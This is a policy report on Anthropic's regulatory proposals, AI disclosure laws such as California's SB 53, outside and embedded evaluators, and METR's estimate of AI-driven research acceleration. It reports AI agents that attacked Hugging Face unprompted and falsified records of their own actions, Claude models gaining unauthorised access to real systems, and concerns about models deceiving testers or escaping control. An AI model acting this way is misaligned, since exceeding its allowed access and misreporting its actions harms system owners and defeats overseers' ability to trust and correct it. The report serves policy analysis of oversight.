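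By May, some security professionals had come to think the wider reaction was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the results depended on how well people directed the models and checked their work.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) resolved part of the disagreement by separating two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

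The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at more than three times their 2025 rate, but companies had also begun to spend far more looking for them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the code of curl, a widely used tool that developers had already examined with other AI systems. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work, though Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better.

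If older models can already find most flaws, keeping a new model off the market won't protect software that nobody repairs. Delaying a model that is unusually good at writing exploits can still help by giving defenders time to make repairs. Epoch AI's findings therefore support Anthropic's requests for faster software repairs at least as strongly as its request for power over model releases.

In June Anthropic's chief executive cited Mythos Preview as the most emblematic evidence that disclosure laws were no longer enough. He had written in January that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", so he could present the new request as meeting a condition he had already set. The evidence was concrete for cyberattacks, but the rules he proposed also covered biological weapons and misalignment, where he was still predicting what might happen.

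### Automated research and autocracy

Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it would shorten the time between a warning, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the arrival of systems that could do much greater harm. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* judged Anthropic's June report on the subject arguably more important than the company's public dispute with the US government that month. Amodei also fears that whoever automates the research first could gain a lead that nobody else could close.

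That possibility makes AI-assisted autocracy more alarming. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Amodei fears that autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove this limit, and that propaganda tailored to each person could make resistance even rarer. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democratic governments that turn these tools on their own citizens. AI companies are further down his list. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a government can be autocratic at home without being aggressive abroad.

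Amodei worries more about AI being used to seize power than about its misuse by individuals and small groups. Yet the June framework would require tests of whether a model could help a terrorist, but not of whether a government or the developer itself could use it to take power. In the accompanying essay, he did suggest civil-liberties laws, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limits on the government's purchase of personal data. To keep AI companies from seizing power, he relied on the framework's general rules and on internal checks such as Anthropic's own trust. For this danger, at least, Anthropic has asked for less binding regulation of companies like itself than its stated beliefs seem to justify.

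### Matching requests to dangers

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the January essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. The table combines those remedies with Anthropic's later requests.

| Danger | Rules for AI developers | Measures for the rest of society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Testing, disclosure and incident reports; embedded evaluators; power to block a release; pacing | Research on how to detect and shut down systems that escape their developers' control |
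| Biological weapons | Testing; protection of models against theft; power to block a release | DNA order screening, disease surveillance, stockpiles of respirators, faster development of vaccines and antivirals |
| Cyberattack | Testing; protection of models against theft; power to block a release | Funding for software security, faster repairs, help for utilities and hospitals |
| Automated AI research | Testing; regular risk reports; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; pacing | No specific programme yet |
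| AI-assisted autocracy | No dedicated test; protection of models against theft helps indirectly | Chip export controls, limits on surveillance and on autonomous weapons |

Anthropic's proposals are much more detailed for some dangers than for others. Its framework lists 13 measures to strengthen society against biological threats and 15 against cyber threats. Some are specific. One would fund the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times its current number of software flaw reports, each in less than seven days. Another would create a reserve of replacement equipment for power grids and water systems. Loss of control and automated research share one paragraph, in which Anthropic admits that the agenda is "less mature" and names a few promising research directions.

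Society therefore depends on developers most for protection against misalignment, the danger their tests may be least able to detect. If a filter fails and someone releases a pathogen, disease surveillance and respirators can still save lives. Nobody has a comparable plan for a misaligned system that has escaped and is copying itself.

The attack on Hugging Face also exposed a gap in the rules for developers. The agents were running inside OpenAI, and some used an unreleased model, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. The framework would require companies to report some incidents to the government within 15 days. But because nobody was hurt, the attack would probably have qualified only if the agents' deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could have disputed. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic requested two months after the attack,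 would address the problem more directly because they could observe a company's work before a release.

### What other beliefs would recommend

Someone who feared only misuse could accept much of Anthropic's programme, including tests for biological and cyber risks, protection against theft, and the measures for the rest of society. They might also favour a law modelled on Project Glasswing, giving defenders access to a dangerous ability before the public. They would see little need for evaluators to look for hidden aims in a model, and much less reason to slow development. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any user telling them to, which has made it hard to believe that misuse is the only danger.

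Someone who thinks powerful AI is far off would reject pacing for now, and would probably let independent evaluation mature as a profession before giving evaluators' verdicts legal force. They would still have reason to act on cyberattacks, which do not require powerful AI. Most of the biological measures would also appeal to them, because respirators and disease surveillance protect people from natural pandemics too. Anthropic makes the same point about many of its proposals for society, and these requests depend least on its forecast.

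If misalignment is the default outcome, Anthropic's requests are far too weak. A test before release comes too late if the model can deceive its developer or escape during training, and it may not work on a model that recognises that it is being tested. Someone who believes this would want governments to ban training more capable systems until developers could prove them safe, and would want an international agreement to enforce the ban. A democratic lead over China would not reassure them much either, since neither side could control what it built.

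Amodei has moved some way towards this position. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for a slower pace. He also accepts that governments may need harsher rules if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He still wants companies to keep building more capable models, though, while they learn to make them safe.

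## Laws that require AI companies to disclose risks

Disclosure requirements were the first of the rules Anthropic sought for AI developers to become law in American states. They are also one of the mildest ways to regulate a developer.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. Under a licensing law, the developer would need a regulator's permission to release the model. Under a law that set a safety standard, it could release the model without permission, but the state could punish it if its safeguards fell below the standard, even if nobody was hurt. Under a liability law, it would choose its own safeguards and pay damages if they failed and someone used the model to do harm. Under a disclosure law, it could release the model once it had published a summary of what it had found and what it had done about it.

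### How Anthropic came to ask for disclosure

Anthropic worked out its position in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that included enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued a developer over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred.

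On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support this version of the bill. It objected most to allowing lawsuits before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might impose the wrong ones on the whole industry. As an example, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

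Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state could punish them only for failing to publish or follow the protocol, or for lying about it. If a weakness in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that AI differs from a product like a laptop because a developer can train a model to refuse. Courts do not blame a laptop's maker when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it.

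Several of Anthropic's smaller requests would have reduced what the state learned. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, because it thought the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It also wanted to remove contractors from the whistleblower provisions.

Legislators accepted many of the changes. They removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but they kept mandatory audits and the short reporting deadline. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September. Eight members of Congress from California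 had written to him calling the dangers it addressed "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*The case for targeted regulation*, which Anthropic published that October, called on governments to act within 18 months. Anthropic wanted a law that would be simple, require transparency, and give companies incentives to make their safety policies effective. It wrote that transparency alone was not enough because companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It also wanted some way to check that what companies published was true.

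By July 2025 Anthropic had dropped most of this. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that large developers publish a safety framework, certify that they are following it, and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The core requirements did not include liability for catastrophes, an outside check on what companies published, or a duty to report incidents. Anthropic called the requirements interim steps while industry, governments and academics agreed on proper standards. It argued that rigid rules would be counterproductive because methods of testing models go out of date within months.

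*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. Starting with disclosure would help because lawmakers could use published frameworks and test results to decide whether a stricter law was necessary and what it should target. Anthropic made a similar argument in March 2025, when it called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence and noted that frontier companies were not required at the time even to have a safety policy.

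In June 2026 Amodei recalled that Anthropic had concluded in those years that transparency was the right approach. That describes 2025 well but simplifies 2024, when the company wanted disclosure backed by liability. Its argument against detailed rules does not explain why it stopped asking for liability, since a court that judges a catastrophe afterwards does not have to predict the right precautions. Politics is a more likely explanation, because SB 1047 had failed and the new federal government opposed regulation. Amodei himself has said that Anthropic's early requests "felt like all that was possible".

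### What California's SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

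SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later training that modifies it. By a common rough estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach this threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold when the law was new.

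SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses internally, but the developer decides what to commit to. The developer must then keep those commitments, so the law goes a little further than disclosure. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

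These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
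- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second condition appears to exclude attacks in which a hacker closely directs the model, however much damage results. This omission is surprising because misuse by skilled attackers is one of the main dangers of models that are good at hacking.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

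- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

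The law also forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but it protects only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Critics attacked this restriction in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who came across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

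Protected employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the duties on frameworks, disclosure and incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A penalty this small can deter a company only by embarrassing it.

The final amendments to SB 53 weakened it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal models confidential. They had also added and then removed a requirement to hire outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *California’s AI Safety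 Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic had requested the same exclusion of contractors in SB 1047, though that doesn't show that it did so again for SB 53.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before it became law. But it thought the bill's compute threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

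### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it to more closely match SB 53. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

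The final act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, the deadline that Anthropic had opposed in California. The act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, which partly addresses Anthropic's complaint that regulators could not keep SB 53 up to date.

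Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) described it as based on the California and New York laws, with additional requirements. The most important is a mandatory outside assessment, which California and New York had both considered and dropped.

Unlike the American laws, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties include reducing serious risks as well as disclosing them, so the European system is closer to a safety standard than the American laws are. It also covers more models and more kinds of harm.

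| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Enacted in mid-2026 | Voluntary code under a binding act |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state | Deadline depends on severity |
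| Outside assessment | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use | Mandatory | The AI Act itself does not mandate it |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties or very large property damage | Similar to California | Similar to California | Also manipulation on a large scale, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure |

SB 53's main duties apply only to very large companies, most of which already published similar documents. Some opponents of AI regulation object that compliance burdens firms and slows innovation, but this objection therefore has limited force against SB 53. Even *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, defends the law on the grounds that disclosure leaves more room for experiment than technical rules or approval before release. The burden could grow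 if many states passed laws with different definitions and deadlines. So far the American laws have mostly converged, and KPMG suggested that they could become a national standard in practice.

### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and much of it came from practices the company had followed for years. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document. The pledge to hold back training, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, was part of the voluntary policy.

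A company can also weaken its binding framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic described the law carefully on this point, saying that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

Critics say SB 53 merely restates what companies already did, and its supporters partly agree. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill codified voluntary commitments, and Anthropic said it would formalise existing practices. Supporters argue that the law is a way to stop companies from abandoning those practices when competition becomes fiercer. The law also made it riskier for companies to be dishonest. Anthropic had warned in 2024 that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its safety policy or test results.

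When a company's safety promises are binding, outsiders can accuse it of breaking the law if it fails to keep them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework and promised in it to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, could find no such tiers for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version, and GPT-6 Astra. The group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

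OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explained how its existing practices matched the legal requirements. That defence is weak on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. The allegation seems strong on its face, since anyone can compare OpenAI's promise with its system cards. But if a court agreed that there were three violations, the penalty could not exceed $3 million.

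The dispute also bears on a more serious objection, that disclosure proves little without verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could catch the alleged breach because a missing assessment is easy to see. If OpenAI had assigned every model a tier but got some of them wrong, outsiders would have had much more trouble finding the error.

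#### Incidents the law missed

The reporting rules did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The attack clearly did not fit three of the four kinds of reportable incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

It is more debatable whether the incident was of the fourth kind, deception by a model. Some agents had falsified records of their own actions. They did so during a test, but the law exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. To count, the deception must also have shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. These agents probably could not have caused one, but many people, including Amodei, took the attack as a warning that their successors might be able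 to.

The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside investigators in, on terms that OpenAI could influence. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents voluntarily. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. But the public learned of OpenAI's connection to a May attack, in which agents hijacked a German website, only through a Reuters investigation. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these events. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for ordinary breaches, but the purpose of SB 53 was to collect evidence about dangerous AI, and these incidents provided some of the best evidence of the year.

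Companies may have reported other incidents in confidence. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and is one of the legislators responsible for overseeing the law, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

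The attack has increased the pressure for stricter rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and Wiener argued that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, but it would at least have required annual outside audits, which might have exposed the weak isolation of OpenAI's tests. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues still considered the law a critical first step, but they also wanted the state to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers has joined OpenAI.

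### Why Anthropic now says disclosure is not enough

Anthropic changed its position in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and only five months after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive now wanted rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, because he thought Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks clear enough. This follows from Anthropic's earlier argument that lawmakers should start with disclosure because the risks were unclear. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic had written that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and it asked for binding regulation slightly less than two years later.

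Its other prediction, that disclosure laws would supply the evidence for stricter ones, has less support. Amodei's main evidence came from a model that Anthropic itself had tested and chosen to publicise, and it probably would have done both without any law. But SB 53 was still new and the RAISE Act had not taken effect, so the laws had had little time to produce evidence.

The framework Anthropic proposed in June would keep disclosure requirements and extend them. Its largest addition would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they offer to customers and any substantially riskier one they use internally. Under SB 53, the public sees assessments only of released models. Anthropic also wants the report to give readers enough information to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knew everything the developer knew.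 Readers could not judge whether a report met that standard, so the framework would also require an independent evaluator to see the full version and publish a review.

Developers would have to certify each year that they followed their safety frameworks, and fines would increase with a company's global revenue. The compute threshold would be a tenth of California's. Contractors could raise concerns through an anonymous channel. Two years earlier, Anthropic had tried to remove contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower provisions.

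Anthropic proposed only modest changes to the definition of an incident. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or some wider catastrophe. The deadline would remain 15 days, compared with three in New York, and developers would still have to report a model's deception only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

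## Testing by outside evaluators

Disclosure laws leave each developer to assess its own models. Anthropic also wants outsiders to check those assessments, and since 2023 it has asked for this under the name of third-party testing. The name covers three activities, which require different kinds of access:

- A capability test measures what a model can do. Evaluators might ask it for help with growing a dangerous virus, or have it attack a simulated company network, and then score the results. They need to use the model, preferably with its safety filters switched off.
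- A risk review examines a developer's argument that its models are safe enough. If the developer relies on filters to stop people from getting help with a virus, reviewers ask how well it tested the filters and what it left out of its report. They need to see unpublished documents.
- Embedded evaluators inspect the company continuously from inside. They can find out whether staff really apply the filters, or what a model did last week when it worked on the company's own software. They need much the same access as an employee.

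A capability test alone cannot show whether a release would be safe, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon may do little harm if good filters block the explanation. To judge the filters, an evaluator has to rely on the developer's documents or observe in person.

### Testing by invitation

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, as cars and aeroplanes do. He said the science of testing AI was at an early stage and asked Congress to fund it. In a March 2024 policy paper, Anthropic proposed that outside bodies test only the largest models, so that small companies would not bear the cost. Both proposals were mainly about testing models' capabilities.

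The American and British governments set up CAISI and AISI to do this testing but did not make it compulsory. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before.

At first, only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may not have been free to decide this, because the US government had temporarily banned exports of an earlier Mythos model that summer, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week, which suggests that American policy did not rule out British testing in general. In either case, the British government had no power to require Anthropic to give AISI access.

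### What the June 2026 framework would require

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposes making outside evaluation compulsory. The requirement would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that has no product yet, which California's revenue test would miss. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. It might eventually add a threshold based on models' capabilities, since the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

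Developers would have six months from the law's enactment to start using at least one qualified evaluator. The framework says only that they must use one "regularly", but the evaluator has to review the developer's latest risk report, and a new report would come out at least every six months.

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, and would have access to the developer's most capable models. The framework does not limit this access to released models. The evaluator could also ask about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe, and the developer would have to give "reasonable responses". The word "reasonable" leaves room for dispute, and the framework gives evaluators no explicit right to interview staff or watch a model in training.

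The evaluator would then publish a review. In it, the evaluator would have to say whether the risk report contained enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and important. The evaluator would also have to say whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. Evaluators would have to keep details such as a model's architecture, size and cost secret, but they could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

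Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the evaluation could not have major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would certify their independence as a condition of a licence or other qualification. Anthropic also suggests that governments consider a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at AI companies, and a common fund so that no evaluator depends on a particular developer for its income.

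These rules would still let a developer choose its evaluator, and it might look for the most lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that graded them. Anthropic suggests that a government agency rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and that highly rated ones be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment is the stronger remedy because it takes the choice away from the developer. But Anthropic offers it only as an option, and it would achieve little while there were only one or two good evaluators.

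Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation profession does not yet exist. It wants governments to help fund evaluators and publish standards for them. Ideally, it says, a government agency would learn to do the whole evaluation itself, and might eventually replace private evaluators.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI had published its own plan for a federal law eight days earlier. Khan (2026) analysed the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security + Technology, an American think tank. The plan would require developers to submit their models to CAISI before release, which was more government testing than Anthropic asked for. However, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. Khan concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

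Under OpenAI's plan, large developers would also hire a private auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. As Khan noted, the auditor would not test whether the company's public report was complete or whether its redactions hid anything important, both of which Anthropic's evaluator would have to address. An advantage of OpenAI's plan is that an auditor can determine fairly objectively whether a company kept its own rules, whereas two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low.

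Both plans depend on private assessors that mostly do not exist yet. Khan suggested that a government team might be faster to set up and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's June framework would let evaluators working outside the company read documents, test models and ask questions. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei proposed letting evaluators work inside AI companies. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He made this the first step of his plan to slow AI development, because companies that agree to slow down need a way to verify that their rivals are doing the same.

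Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The precedent fits the law he wants better than it fits what Anthropic has done so far, because bank supervisors have state authority, while Anthropic's evaluators work at the company's invitation.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six members, who have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis the team publishes. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

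Anthropic made a real concession when it gave up its veto over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had stopped publication, the public might never have known that the review existed.

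Preparing to share records with an outside evaluator had already led Anthropic to discover an incident it had overlooked. In July, the company reported three cases of unauthorised access, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its staff might not have looked again if METR had not been waiting for the records.

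### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's most detailed work at Anthropic began before the embedded arrangement and examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, and did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

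According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased models. It did see test scores for some of those models, which outsiders normally don't get.

#### The estimate

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen in two periods:

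acceleration = (annual gain since October 2025) / (annual gain from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So Anthropic's models had improved about as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the old rate.

METR also tried other ways of analysing the scores, which gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When it included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It thought that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is less informative about open-ended research, which is harder to score.

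METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), and without it progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

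#### The redactions

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether the findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redacted material hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

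Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep out information that could help other developers progress faster. That fits its stated wish to slow the field, but the information would also be commercially valuable to a rival, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary for having a report at all. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

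Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made a more general objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She argued that there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims are not precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, so it is too early to talk of "auditing". If she is right, researchers still have to develop the standards that auditors would apply, and they need access to the best evidence to do it well.

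#### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

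The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

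The public statement was not false. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and the policy leaves some room for interpretation. But the statement fell short of the standard for public risk reports that the company had proposed two months earlier. A reader of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was about whether the pace had doubled. Nobody could have found this by testing Claude, because the evidence was the difference between two documents.

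METR published both pieces of work on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the public parts of METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it had begun warning investors before METR's publication, so the timing does not prove that METR persuaded it. The review at least allowed outsiders to dispute Anthropic's judgement with evidence from inside the company.

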